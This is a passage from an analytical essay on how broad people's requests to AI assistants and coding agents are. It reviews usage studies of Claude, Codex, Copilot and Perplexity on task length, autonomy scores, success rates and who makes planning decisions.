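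They also point out that the effect on workers depends on why directive use rose. If it rose because better models could complete more tasks, the people who do those tasks would be at greater risk. If it rose because users were learning how to delegate, workers who adapted well could see more demand and higher pay. The later finding that experienced users are less directive weakens the second explanation but doesn't establish the first.

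In June 2026 Anthropic compared work conversations in chat and Cowork that involved the tasks of the best-paid third of occupations with those that involved the tasks of the worst-paid third. In conversations involving the better-paid occupations' tasks, Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn, and users took 1.53 times as many turns. Anthropic argues that if people stay involved in the most valuable work, AI looks more like a support for labour than a replacement for it.

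The finding shows that more output from Claude doesn't have to mean less involvement from the user. But like the labels, it doesn't show whether jobs are lost, because the agency's three remaining copywriters would be just as involved as the original four.

Employment records are a better guide because they let researchers compare the labels with what happened to jobs. Anthropic notes that Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen have used its distinction between handing a task over and working through it with the assistant to study shifts in the labour market.

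Support and displacement can occur together, as they have at Anthropic. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August 2026 AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. The company was producing more code per person and closing more sales per representative. The researchers also followed individual employees over time and found that their output rose as they took up new AI tools. Over the same period, the share of junior positions in the company's technical hiring fell.

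A smaller share doesn't necessarily mean fewer junior hires, since total hiring may have grown. A company that builds AI also isn't a typical employer. Wilmers and colleagues find that hiring managers increasingly look for autonomy and judgment, which could work against juniors regardless of how the remaining staff use Claude. A usage study would measure only the gains of people who already have jobs, because applicants who aren't hired have no work sessions to sample.

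## How narrow are the requests?

A typical Claude.ai conversation probably contains one task that would take a skilled person around an hour, and leaves Claude a moderate amount to decide. Whether that makes the request narrow depends on what "broad" means. A request can be broad because it would take a person a long time, contains several tasks, leaves a lot to the assistant's judgment, or doesn't specify what a finished result looks like.

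| Sense of "broad" | A request that is broad in this sense | Measure in the Economic Index |
|---|---|---|
| Long | "Translate this 300-page contract" | Human-time estimate |
| Several tasks | "Translate this letter, then draft a reply" | Share of conversations with multiple tasks |
| Much left to judgment | "Pick a name for my bakery" | Autonomy score from 1 to 5 |
| Open end state | "Make my website better" | None |

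The time a task takes doesn't show how narrow the request is. Translating a long contract might take a translator weeks, but the text determines nearly all of her choices. Claude can name a bakery in seconds, even though almost any name is possible.

None of the labels described so far measures how much a request leaves open about the end result. The autonomy score comes closest, but it combines choices about the goal with choices about the method, so a request with a clear goal and one with a vague goal could both get a 4. If the baker asks Claude to make her order form accept Saturday orders, Claude may have to make dozens of decisions about the code, but she can check in a minute whether the form works. If she asks for a better website, Claude also has to decide what "better" means, and she has no test for when it's finished.

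Researchers could measure how open a request is by asking a classifier whether a stranger who had read only the request could tell when the work was done. The published data contain at most a hint of how open requests are. In June 2026, Anthropic compared how many years of education a reader would need to understand each prompt and each response. Responses required about one more year than prompts on average, and the gap was widest where users described something to build, at 2.6 years for images and graphics and 1.9 for games. This may be because Claude supplies more of the content when the goal is open. But the gap was about zero for blog posts, which can be just as open, and Anthropic notes that prompts are often terse and informal while Claude writes polished prose.

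### How long are the tasks?

The measures of length, number of tasks, autonomy and success come from fixed questions that Appel and colleagues asked Claude about the November 2025 transcripts. They took the question about task length, with minimal changes, from Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025). The original question is how many hours "a competent professional would need to complete the tasks done by the ...". The model must assume that this professional has the right skills and tools and knows all the background. It writes two to five sentences of reasoning, then gives a number, such as 0.5 for half an hour.

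The estimate therefore covers what Claude did, which can be much less than what the user wanted. If the baker asks for help opening a second shop and gets a one-page checklist, the model should estimate how long it takes to write the checklist. The estimate also leaves out the hours a professional would spend reading files and asking questions before starting.

Three other questions concern breadth or how well Claude handles it: whether the user handles multiple tasks in the conversation, how much decision-making the user leaves to Claude (from 1, "none", to 5, "extreme"), and whether Claude completed the task successfully. The researchers had the model reason in writing before it rated task length and autonomy, because this substantially improved its ratings. For success, answers to a simple question matched human ratings better than answers to a detailed one.

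These are the averages for all of Claude.ai, for two groups of similar Claude.ai requests, and for the API:

| Measure | All Claude.ai | Software development | Personal life management | API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-time estimate | 3.1 hours | 3.3 hours | 1.8 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Multiple tasks | 9% | 8% | 10% | – |
| Autonomy score | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.5 | Lower than on Claude.ai |
| Success | 67% | 61% | 78% | 49% |

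The typical request could be much smaller than the average of 3.1 hours, because a few long requests can raise an average. If nine requests would each take a person 15 minutes and a tenth would take 29 hours, the average would also be 3.1 hours.

There is good reason to suspect something like this in the real data. In its November 2025 study of 100,000 Claude.ai conversations, Anthropic estimated that the tasks would take a person 1.4 hours on average. People are unlikely to have started bringing Claude tasks twice as long by the middle of that month, so the difference more likely comes from how the averages were calculated. In that study, Anthropic took the median estimate for each O\*NET task and then averaged the medians, because Claude sometimes estimates that a programming task would take a person years. If the 3.1 hours is a plain average over conversations, a few such outliers could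 account for much of the difference.

The median conversation is probably also shorter than 1.4 hours, because averaging the medians still gives long tasks a lot of weight. "Around an hour" is a guess based on this.

Task length also depends on the subject. In the November study, management tasks averaged 2.0 hours, legal tasks 1.8 and education tasks 1.7, while food preparation, repair and transport tasks took 0.3 to 0.5 hours. Among the longest tasks was developing curricula, which users did in 11 minutes and Claude estimated would have taken a person 4.5 hours.

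### How good are the time estimates?

Claude's estimates correlate strongly across different wordings of the question. Anthropic tried each of several wordings on 1,800 conversations that users had agreed to share. The correlations between wordings ranged from 0.89 to 0.93 on a logarithmic scale, which compares estimates by ratio. But the correlations could be this high even if one wording produced estimates twice as large as another, so they don't show that the number of hours is right.

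For an outside check, Anthropic used 1,000 software tasks from open-source projects whose developers had estimated the time in advance and then tracked it:

| Who made the estimate | Correlation of rankings with actual times | Correlation of logarithms with actual times |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shown ten solved examples | 0.39 | 0.48 |

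Anthropic concludes that Claude is only slightly worse than the developers at estimating task length. That is fair for the correlations based on rankings, but less so for those based on logarithms. Squaring the logarithmic correlations shows that the developers' estimates account for about 45% of the variation in the logarithm of task length, and Claude's for about 21%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Claude, though, because the developers knew the code and Claude had only a title and a description.

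Unlike in this test, Claude sees the whole conversation when it makes estimates for the Economic Index, which should help. The Index also lets Claude reason first, whereas the test's prompt for software tasks required a number without an explanation. The Index's estimates may be better than those in the test, at least for software. Anthropic acknowledges that it has no real-world data to check the estimates for other kinds of work.

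METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) comes closer to the situation in the Index. It compared a model's time estimates with 34 human ones, 26 of them from staff who estimated the time for their own sessions with coding agents. On average, the model's estimates were within a factor of two to three of the human ones, and the logarithms of the two had a correlation of 0.83. This is encouraging, but the sample is small, and the human figures were also estimates rather than measured times.

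In Anthropic's software test, Claude overestimated the length of short tasks and underestimated the length of long ones, and it leaned toward overestimates overall. If it does the same with conversations, the real spread is wider than the published figures, with more five-minute requests and more week-long ones.

There is less outside evidence for the other measures. Appel and colleagues compared the new classifiers' answers with a human researcher's on a small set of Claude.ai transcripts from users who had sent Anthropic feedback. For the API, they used internal and artificial data. They describe the measures as directionally right but not exact. They also cite a benchmark for one further measure, the education needed to understand a prompt, which is higher for tasks from occupations where more workers have degrees. They cite no benchmark for the autonomy score or for multiple tasks.

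### Does Claude fail more often on longer tasks?

Success rates fall as tasks get longer, and they fall much faster on the API than on Claude.ai. In the API data, Appel and colleagues found a success rate of around 60% for tasks that would take a person less than an hour and roughly 45% for tasks that would take five hours or more. A straight line through the API data reaches 50% at 3.5 hours. The line for Claude.ai is much flatter and, when extrapolated, reaches 50% at about 19 hours.

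The researchers compare these figures with METR's "task horizon", the longest task that a model completes at least half the time. For software tasks, METR's figure was 2 hours for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released after the sample week. The API result lies between the two. But METR gives every model the same set of tasks, while users choose what to bring to Claude.

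This choice can hide most of a decline. Suppose there are 100 jobs in the world that would take a person ten hours, and Claude could do 20 of them. People have some idea of what works, so they bring Claude 15 of those 20 and only 10 of the other 80. The usage data then contain 25 ten-hour jobs, of which Claude completes 15. Its success rate looks like 60%, though its true rate is 20%. In general,

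observed rate = true rate × P(brought | Claude can do it) / P(brought)

which here is 0.20 × 0.75 / 0.25 = 0.60. If people are choosier about long jobs than about short ones, which seems likely because a failure costs them more, the observed curve will be flatter than the true one.

The bias can also go the other way. Appel and colleagues point out that users may give a better model harder versions of the same O\*NET tasks. The curve could then stay where it was, or even get worse, while the model improved.

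The way people work on Claude.ai probably flattens its line further. Appel and colleagues suggest that a long conversation breaks a complex task into smaller steps and lets the user correct Claude after each one. If so, 19 hours is the length of a job that a person and Claude could finish together half the time, perhaps through dozens of requests, rather than the length of a single request.

The lines describe O\*NET tasks, not individual requests. Each point averages over a group of tasks, and a "debugging" task can be anything from correcting one line to reorganising a whole program. This probably explains why the average API record, a 1.7-hour task, has a 49% success rate, although the fitted line puts success at that length above 50%. Common tasks must succeed less often than rare ones of the same length. Programming may be the reason, since it makes up about half of API traffic and has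 a below-average success rate on Claude.ai.

Claude also does the rating, and on the API it is given only part of the work. It may rate a single request and response from the middle of a long job as unfinished, even if the job went well. This could explain some of the gap between 67% and 49%.

### What is left to Claude's judgment

The autonomy score varies clearly with the kind of output. In the June 2026 data, Anthropic found the lowest scores for calculations, translations and question-and-answer exchanges, and the highest for apps and websites, games and presentations. Anthropic's explanation is that tasks that are easy to specify involve little autonomy, while the higher-scoring tasks require choosing among many options.

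The score seems to depend on how far the request and the material that comes with it determine the result, rather than on how easy the task is to describe. The baker can describe her website in a single sentence, which is why Claude has so much to decide. The tenant's request for a translation is just as short, but the landlord's letter determines what the translation has to say. If the baker had attached a ten-page specification with the colours, wording and layout of every page, her request would have been longer and would have left Claude less to decide.

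Types of output with higher autonomy scores also tend to take more computation. Across chat and Cowork, the correlation between a type's average autonomy and its median token use is 0.68, which is strong but leaves more than half of the variation between types unexplained (0.68² is about 0.46). The correlation between individual conversations can also be much weaker than the correlation between category averages. Translating the 300-page contract would use a huge number of tokens and leave Claude little to decide, while naming the bakery would use few tokens and leave it a lot to decide. Token use is therefore a poor substitute for the autonomy score for a single request.

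The score may partly measure how involved the user stays, not just how much the request left open, because Appel and colleagues describe it as running from active collaboration to full delegation. If the baker asks for a website and then makes every decision herself during the conversation, a low score would be reasonable even though her opening request was broad.

### Handing over a task doesn't make it broad

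Automation and breadth are easy to confuse, because "delegating more" can mean either handing over more tasks or handing over bigger ones. In January, Appel and colleagues gave "Translate this paragraph into French" as a case of high automation and low autonomy. Anthropic's stock example of a directive request, "translate this document", likewise asks for one of the outputs with the least autonomy. Six invented requests show how the two can combine:

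| Request | How the user and Claude divide the work | How much is left to Claude | End state |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tenant pastes in her letter and leaves with a translation | Automation (directive) | Little | Closed |
| The baker asks for a website in one prompt and publishes the result | Automation (directive) | A lot | Open |
| The baker pastes in error messages until her form accepts Saturday orders | Automation (feedback loop) | Some | Closed |
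| The tenant, who knows some Portuguese, works out the wording of one clause with Claude | Augmentation (task iteration) | Little | Nearly closed |
| The baker and Claude plan a second shop over an afternoon | Augmentation (task iteration) | A fair amount | Open |
| The patient asks what "idiopathic" means | Augmentation (learning) | Little | Closed |

If everyone switched from the fifth request to the first, the automation share would rise and requests would become narrower. Someone who saw only that share might conclude that people were trusting Claude with more.

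Automation is much more common on the API than on Claude.ai, yet the average API task is only a little over half as long, and API users leave Claude less to decide at every level of complexity. For example, a shop's program might use Claude to sort each email into one of five folders. Because each API record is a single request, the figures may exaggerate the contrast.

Appel and colleagues found that, on both Claude.ai and the API, the share of automated conversations is essentially unrelated to how many years of schooling a reader would need to understand the prompt. People hand over sophisticated tasks about as readily as simple ones. The autonomy score on Claude.ai, however, rises slightly with the schooling needed.

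The two measures do vary together across countries. Countries where people use Claude more have less automation, lower autonomy scores and shorter tasks. Appel and colleagues interpret this as people in richer countries using Claude more as a collaborator. Another possible explanation is that frequent users bring Claude many small tasks that occasional users wouldn't bother with. If so, requests could get narrower as Claude spreads, even if people trust it more.

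### Are most requests narrow?

The best evidence that requests are narrow is that people seldom combine tasks. Only 9% of Claude.ai conversations contain more than one task, close to Anthropic's estimate of how many cover more than one topic. This shows how people organise their conversations but is weak evidence of how much they delegate, because a single task can be broad. Building a website counts as one task, while the tenant who wants a translation and a polite reply has two small ones.

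Task length also supports the claim. If the median task would take a person about an hour, at least half of the conversations involve no more work than that. An hour is a short piece of work in most office jobs, though it's long for the kind of question people type into a search engine.

The kinds of output also suggest that many requests are narrow. About a third of chat and Cowork conversations produce explanations, guidance and similar replies, and many of these answer a specific question. Some don't, because a request for guidance can be as broad as "What should I do with my life?"

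The autonomy score is the main evidence against the claim. Its average of 3.4 is above the middle of the scale, which is hard to square with most requests leaving Claude little to decide. Suppose that a share *p* of conversations get a 2, and the rest average 4. Then

2p + 4(1 − p) = 3.4

and *p* is 30%. If some of the low scores were 1 instead of 2, the share would be smaller still. For more than half of the conversations to score 2 or less, nearly all the others would have to get a 5, which means that users leave Claude an "extreme" amount to decide. That isn't believable for a product that people mostly use for explanations, documents and advice.

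But the scale has no fixed meaning outside the classifier's judgment. A model asked how much it decided may lean towards a 3 or a 4, just as people filling in questionnaires avoid the ends of a scale. The classifier gave the same average, 3.5, to debugging software and to managing everyday life, which suggests that it doesn't distinguish finely between kinds of request. The score is more useful for comparing outputs or products than for estimating how many requests are narrow.

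Most requests are narrow in the sense that each is a single task of about an hour or less. The evidence leans against the idea that most leave Claude little to decide, and nobody has measured how many have a closed end state.

Even where most requests are narrow, most of the chatbot's work may go into the broader ones. Anthropic's token figures imply that a work conversation that builds an app uses over 15 times as many tokens as a typical explanation. If people asked for an explanation in 80 of 100 conversations and an app in the other 20, the apps would use about 79% of the tokens (300 ÷ 380, counting each explanation as one unit and each app as 15). A company planning its computing capacity would therefore care about the token share, even though counting conversations better describes what people usually ask for.

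### Large projects in small pieces

All of these figures describe individual conversations or API records, but a single project can span several. The baker might ask for a colour scheme on Monday, a menu layout on Tuesday and help with the order form on Wednesday. If the site would take a professional 30 hours and she spreads it over 20 conversations, each one looks like a 1.5-hour task, close to the average in Anthropic's November study. Anthropic acknowledges in the study that its estimates don't account for work that continues across several sessions.

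Counting conversations also gives extra weight to projects that people split across several conversations. Suppose two bakers build the same website, one from a single prompt and the other in 19 conversations. In the data, 19 of the 20 requests would be narrow, even though one of the two bakers delegated the whole site.

How serious this is depends on who divided the project. If the baker did, the requests really were narrow. She kept the plan in her head, decided what came next, and gave Claude one piece at a time. The data then accurately show what she delegated, and would mislead only someone who used them to measure how much Claude contributed to the site. Much use may look like this. Anthropic reports that its own employees use Claude in 60% of their work, but that most say they can "fully delegate" only 0–20% of it, because they usually have to supervise and check. These employees aren't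 typical workers, and the figures are self-reported, but even people who know the product well are apparently still handing over parts of a task while staying in charge of the whole.

The labels are misleading if software divided the project into separate requests. An agentic tool can turn a one-sentence request for a website into hundreds of API records, which Anthropic cannot link. Each record could be short and leave Claude little to decide, even though the user delegated almost everything. The API's 1.7 hours and low autonomy scores therefore don't show that businesses delegate only small tasks.

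Measuring whole conversations can also make requests look broader than they are. The human-time estimate on Claude.ai covers a whole conversation, which may contain a dozen requests. If a three-hour task took 12 messages, the average message delegated 15 minutes of work. The same conversation can therefore cover only part of the baker's project and still combine many separate requests.

Anthropic probably has the data to measure how often people split projects across sessions. It could use a classifier to count how many of each survey respondent's sampled sessions belong to the same project, then estimate the human time for the whole project. The result would be a lower bound because sampling would miss some sessions, but it would still show whether the one-hour tasks are mostly self-contained or mostly parts of larger projects.

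## What changes when the assistant can act on its own?

An assistant that can act does much more work per instruction, and the largest requests people send to such tools have grown quickly. But most users still decide what gets done. In a public dataset of coding sessions, users correct or interrupt the agent about half the time.

If the baker wants customers to pay through her website, she can ask an agentic tool in one sentence. The tool can then open the site's files, find the order form, add the payment code, run the site, read the error message and try again. The model picks an action, and other software carries it out and returns the result to the model, which picks the next action. Programmers call this cycle an agent loop.

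Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) describe these loops in GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, using sampled records from June 2026 that cover 3.2 million users and 13 million sessions. Users start few turns, but each turn sets off a loop with about one tool action per model call. The records contain 761 million model calls, or about 59 per session, so counting each call as a request would split up the work, as it does in Anthropic's API data.

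### Who uses Codex?

Johnston and colleagues compare people with personal accounts, people with business or enterprise accounts, and OpenAI's own staff. These are their figures for June 2026:

| | Individual users | Organisational users | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used Codex in the previous 28 days | Under 1% | 17.3% | Nearly all |
| Codex's share of output tokens | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
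| Ran agents in parallel during one week | 36.1% | 32.6% | 89.3% |
| Used a skill (reusable instructions) during one week | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |

The first row covers everyone who used either ChatGPT or Codex. The last two cover only Codex users.

Codex started from a small base, but its weekly users increased more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026, and OpenAI puts them at more than 5 million. According to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026), the organisational share in the first row was just above 0% in August 2025.

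The few individuals who use Codex use it heavily. If exactly 1% of individual users had used it, the average Codex user would have generated

(16.5 / 1) / (83.5 / 100) ≈ 20

times as many tokens there as the average individual user generated on ChatGPT. The true share is below 1%, so the ratio must be higher. For organisational users, it is about 10. These ratios overstate how much more people get from Codex, because an agent's output includes commands and discarded drafts that the user may never read.

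The differences between the groups can't be due to the models alone, since all three groups can use Codex. Johnston and colleagues point to factors such as access to files, management expectations and training. The best evidence for this comes from OpenAI's legal and recruiting teams, which barely used Codex in January 2026. By early April, Codex produced about 20% of the output tokens in late-adopting teams like these, and within another month it produced about 75%. OpenAI was running training sessions and encouraging staff to use Codex at the time. Other companies could presumably do the same, but few let their staff use AI without limits.

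In *How agents are transforming work* (2026), OpenAI emphasises the growth in Codex use among people who aren't developers. It reports that the number of non-developers rose 137-fold among individual users and 189-fold among organisational users between August 2025 and June 2026. Developers still made up nearly 60% of individual users and about two-thirds of organisational users in June, based on the sum of the paper's rounded shares.

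The growth multiples may also be too high. Johnston and colleagues classified people as developers or non-developers by their requests in the 30 days before 11 June 2026. Someone who tried Codex in August 2025 and soon stopped using it would have no label. If the researchers left such people out, the starting numbers were too low.

### What do people ask agents to do?

Johnston and colleagues sorted Codex requests by the outcome the user wanted. In all three groups, the most common categories involve software, such as writing, explaining and testing code, and managing the systems that run it. Organisational users concentrate more on writing and understanding code, while OpenAI staff use Codex more for research and business work.

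One of these categories, "application management", includes non-technical tasks such as filling in forms and clicking through websites for the user, as well as configuring Codex itself. If the baker has Codex enter her weekly orders on a supplier's website, that task counts towards a category that the researchers describe as tied to software production.

Johnston and colleagues also describe Codex use as mostly production, whereas a large share of ChatGPT use is asking. That's plausible, but they don't report how Codex requests divide between asking and doing. Questions about existing code are among the most common detailed categories of Codex requests, and in one week of June only 60.3% of Codex turns used an external tool, compared with 21.9% of ChatGPT turns.

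People ask coding agents a lot of questions in other data too. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions, containing more than 229,000 prompts, from developers who had installed a tool that records their work with coding agents and publishes it alongside their code. Requests to understand existing code made up 18.2% of prompts, more than any other specific purpose, while requests for new code made up 12.1%. Another 31.5% fell under "other", partly because the classifier processed each prompt without its context, and prompts like "yes, do that" are unclear on their own.

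Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from roughly 235,000 people. People used about 56% of the sessions to write, fix or test code or to orchestrate other agents, 17% to operate software, 14% to plan or explore, and 13% to analyze data or write prose. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent analyzing data or writing prose rose from about 10% to 20%.

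These tools were first made for programmers, so their data are weak evidence of what the general public would delegate to an agent. The AI search company Perplexity has data on a broader product, its web browser Comet, whose assistant can act on websites. In *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025) studied hundreds of millions of interactions with Comet.

Personal use accounted for 55% of Comet queries, professional use for 30% and education for 16%. Yang and colleagues sorted the queries into 90 kinds of task, and the ten most common made up 55% of the total. *AI Agent Adoption Study*, a summary of the research on the DAIR.AI Academy website, reports that productivity and learning together accounted for 57% of agentic queries, and that people tend to start with media and travel and later move to more intellectually demanding topics. So agents aren't inherently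 tools for work, and much of the contrast between Codex and ChatGPT probably comes from who chose Codex and why.

### How large are the requests?

Johnston and colleagues estimated the size of Codex requests by prompting gpt-5-mini for the number of minutes of hands-on work an experienced person would need to do what the user asked without AI. They instructed the model to leave out waiting, approvals and the time Codex itself takes, and to answer zero if the user asked for nothing substantive.

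OpenAI's measure differs from Anthropic's human-time estimate, which covers the work Claude did. If the baker asks for a complete accounting system and Codex fails after ten minutes, her request still counts as weeks of work. That makes OpenAI's measure better for studying what people try to delegate, but it doesn't show how much Codex accomplished.

Johnston and colleagues then calculated the share of individual Codex users who sent at least one request above a given size each month:

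| Estimated human time | December 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 30 minutes | – | 80.6% |
| More than one hour | 35.4% | 70.2% |
| More than eight hours | 2.1% | 25.6% |

According to OpenAI's summary, more than 70% of "users" asked for a task of over an hour in May. "Users" here means individuals who used Codex, who make up fewer than 1% of OpenAI's individual users.

Readers can learn very little about the typical request from the table. Suppose the baker sends Codex 40 requests in May. Thirty-nine are for small changes, such as correcting a price, that would take a person five minutes each. The other is for a program to track her flour and butter, which would take a person ten hours to write. That one request is enough to count her in all three rows. If every user were like her, the table would show 100% in each row for May.

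More generally, if a share *p* of requests exceed some size, and each user sends *n* independent requests a month, the share of users with at least one such request is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 6% of requests take more than an hour, a person who makes 20 independent requests has a 71% chance of making at least one that long. The figure for May is therefore compatible with only about one request in 17 taking more than an hour.

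By the same formula, the share can rise even if the requests themselves don't change. If people had simply sent 2.8 times as many requests in May as in December, the one-hour share would have risen from 35.4% to about 70%. The eight-hour share would have risen from 2.1% to only about 6%, but it reached 25.6%. Heavier use alone would explain that increase only if people had sent at least 12 times as many requests. Very large requests therefore probably became a larger fraction of all requests, though they may still be rare.

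The user base also changed. The number of users grew more than fivefold between January and June, so most of those active in May were probably not using Codex in December. The table can't show whether existing users became more ambitious or new users were more ambitious to begin with. Tracking the same accounts from December to May would help settle this.

Large requests tend to come at the start of a thread. In May, the first turn was more than twice as likely as the fourth to involve work that would take a person over an hour. Johnston and colleagues infer that people first ask for the broadest piece of work and then make narrower refinements. That's probably right, but many threads never reach a fourth turn, so the first and fourth turns come from different sets of threads. Comparing them within the same threads would be better.

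If this pattern holds generally, studies that sample single messages will make delegation look narrower than it is. Suppose the baker asks for the stock program and then sends nine small corrections. A study that samples one of her ten messages at random has a 90% chance of picking a correction, even though she delegated the whole program in her first message.

### How far can the estimates be trusted?

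The size estimates come from a sample of 0.1% of individual accounts, limited to people who let OpenAI train models on their data. With millions of people using Codex, the sample could still include a few thousand of them by May. Bias is a more serious problem than sample size, because people who work with confidential code are especially likely to opt out, and many of them do large professional projects. The figures also leave out organisational users, who are far more likely to use Codex.

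The researchers tested gpt-5-mini on 1,000 random problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming website. Its time estimates correlated at 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest solvers and at 0.69 with the site's difficulty scores. The estimates were generally longer than the fastest solvers' times, partly because those solvers were unusually quick, according to the researchers.

This is decent evidence that the model can tell easy programming problems from hard ones, but it doesn't show that a task labelled "eight hours" would take about that long. Codeforces problems are self-contained puzzles, whereas an eight-hour request might involve understanding an unfamiliar program or writing a market report. OpenAI calls the thresholds "directional rather than exact".

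The estimates also don't measure time saved. Epoch AI, a research institute that analysed contributions to Codex's own code, warns that such estimates give only an upper bound on time saved, because engineers without AI would build less or build differently. Similarly, without Codex, the baker might have kept using her notebook rather than paid someone for ten hours of work on a stock program.

### Parallel agents, long runs and reusable instructions

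Johnston and colleagues count agents as running in parallel if turns in different threads overlap for more than 30 seconds. During the week they studied, about two-thirds of individual and organisational Codex users never ran agents in parallel, and most of the rest never ran more than two at once. Among OpenAI staff, 28.6% ran five or more at once at some point.

These figures are hard to reconcile with one from earlier in June. Axios reported in *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) that more than 60% of users have two or more Codex tasks under way at once at some point in the day. A figure for a single day should be lower than one for a whole week, but this one is nearly twice as high. Axios may have been given data on a more active group, or on tasks that were open rather than running. The paper's figure is more useful because its definition is clear.

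On 11 June, the median OpenAI employee's agents ran for a total of 2.5 hours. For employees at the 99th percentile, the recent daily average was about 71 hours, equivalent to about three agents running day and night. The total can exceed 24 hours because the researchers add up overlapping turns. Outside OpenAI, agents run for much less time, and typical use is intermittent.

Running time can also be misleading as a measure of delegation. The researchers count pauses of up to 30 minutes, so an agent may spend some of that time waiting for a reply. Individual turns are also usually short. In SWE-chat's Claude Code sessions, the median was about 20 seconds, and only one turn in a thousand took 55 minutes or more.

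A skill is a set of instructions, sometimes with files or software attached, that an agent can reuse. The share of Codex users who invoked one in a given week rose from 5.4% on 1 March to 26.6% on 11 June. Some skills, such as image generation, come with Codex, and their use is weak evidence of how someone organises their work. But Johnston and colleagues report that much of the growth came from plugins, which connect Codex to other services, and from skills that users or their organisations wrote.

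Skills make it harder to judge how broad a request is. The baker could write a skill that lists her suppliers, usual quantities and spending limit, then type "Do the Friday order" each week. The agent would have little to decide, even though the request itself looks vague. The instructions for the size estimates tell gpt-5-mini to ignore "copied helper instructions", so it may miss some of this detail.

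### Does the product change how people delegate?

People who open an agentic tool may already want to hand over more work, so researchers need to compare similar tasks in different products to isolate the tool's own effect on delegation.

In its June 2026 report, Anthropic used an autonomy score from 1 to 5 to rate how much Claude decides. The average score was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork. About two-thirds of that gap, or 0.25 points, came from people delegating more when they did the same tasks, and the rest came from differences in the kinds of output they wanted. Claude Code scored higher for 26 of 31 kinds of output, and the gap for scripts and code snippets was 0.53 points.

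Blog posts are still the most striking case, with a median of one prompt against 13 rounds. But the median could be one because some people use Claude Code to produce posts in bulk with fixed instructions. If so, they may have made most of their choices before the session began.

Claude Code sessions also use stronger models more often. Opus, Anthropic's more capable line, was used in 54% of them, compared with 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. Among conversations with Sonnet, a less capable line, the gap was still 0.26 points. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model.

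The evidence supports that, with two qualifications. The gap may partly reflect differences between the people who choose each product, which comparing usage within one model doesn't remove. Grouping Cowork with chat also probably makes the gap look smaller than it is between Claude Code and chat alone, because Cowork is an agentic tool too.

Perplexity's second study, *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, June 2026), comes closer to holding the task constant. It compared Search, a conversational assistant, with Computer, a general-purpose agent, using sessions that began with nearly identical queries. Computer worked autonomously for 26 minutes per session, about 47 times as long as Search's 33 seconds.

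People can type the same request and want different things. Someone who types "compare flour suppliers near Porto" into Search may want a quick list, while someone who types it into Computer may expect a spreadsheet with prices. And 26 minutes of machine work isn't necessarily better than 33 seconds. Still, the comparison shows that it can be very hard to tell from the text of a request how much work the assistant will do.

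The cost model in *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* offers an explanation of why people use agents for larger tasks. An agent has higher fixed costs, including the effort of delegating to it, but each further step costs less. In a simple version, a task with *n* steps costs *F* + *cn*, where *F* is the fixed cost and *c* the cost per step. The agent is cheaper when

n > (F_agent − F_chat) / (c_chat − c_agent)

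Suppose it takes the baker 12 minutes to brief an agent and check its work, plus one minute per step, while chat takes two minutes plus three minutes per step. The agent is then faster for any job with more than five steps. Chat is faster for looking up one supplier's opening hours, and the agent is faster for comparing twenty suppliers. If she learns to brief the agent in half the time, it becomes faster for some smaller jobs too. So the average request to an agent could get smaller even as people delegate more.

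Yang and colleagues also find that people combine several connected tasks in one query more often with Computer than with Search. The baker might ask Computer to find suppliers, compare their prices and draft an order to the cheapest. By contrast, 9% of ordinary Claude.ai conversations contain more than one task, which suggests that whether people keep requests separate depends partly on the tool.

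### Who makes the decisions?

Even when an agent does nearly all the work, the user can make the important choices. In its study of Claude Code sessions, Anthropic had a classifier list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute each to the user or Claude. Planning decisions concern what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done, while execution decisions include which files to change and what code to write.

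On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions. When the baker asks for card payments, she might decide which cards to accept and whether customers must pay in advance, while Claude decides how to write the code.

This measure separates choices about the goal from choices about the method, while the autonomy score combines them. It is the closest these studies come to measuring whether a request leaves the end state open, although the 70% includes other planning decisions as well as decisions about when the work is done. The result depends on which decisions the classifier counts as meaningful, because Claude makes many small choices whenever it writes code.

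A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt led to around ten actions and 2,400 words of output. Claude took about eight actions per turn when users made most execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made most planning decisions.

People who knew more about the task got more work out of each prompt. The classifier rated users' expertise in the specific task, not their job or their general ability to code. Novices' prompts typically led to five actions and 600 words, while experts' led to 12 actions and 3,200 words.

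Much of this gap reflects other differences, such as the kind of task. After controlling for the type and value of the work, the user's occupation, the month and the model family, Anthropic found that each step up the five-point expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions and 13% more output. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 1.4 times as many actions (1.09⁴) and 1.6 times as much output (1.13⁴), compared with 2.4 and 5.3 times without the controls.

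Expert sessions also succeeded more often. Anthropic counts a success as verified if the transcript contains firm evidence of it, such as passing tests or the user's confirmation. Novice sessions met this standard 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. A coding background mattered less. Among sessions that produced code, the verified success rate was 34% for people in software occupations and 29% for everyone else.

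Part of the link between expertise and success comes from how they were measured. One sign of expertise was what the user asked Claude to verify, and someone who asks for tests is more likely to have evidence of success, such as passing tests, in the transcript. But novices were also less likely to achieve even partial success (77%, against 91% to 92%), which doesn't require such evidence. The advantage of expertise is probably real but smaller than the difference in verified success.

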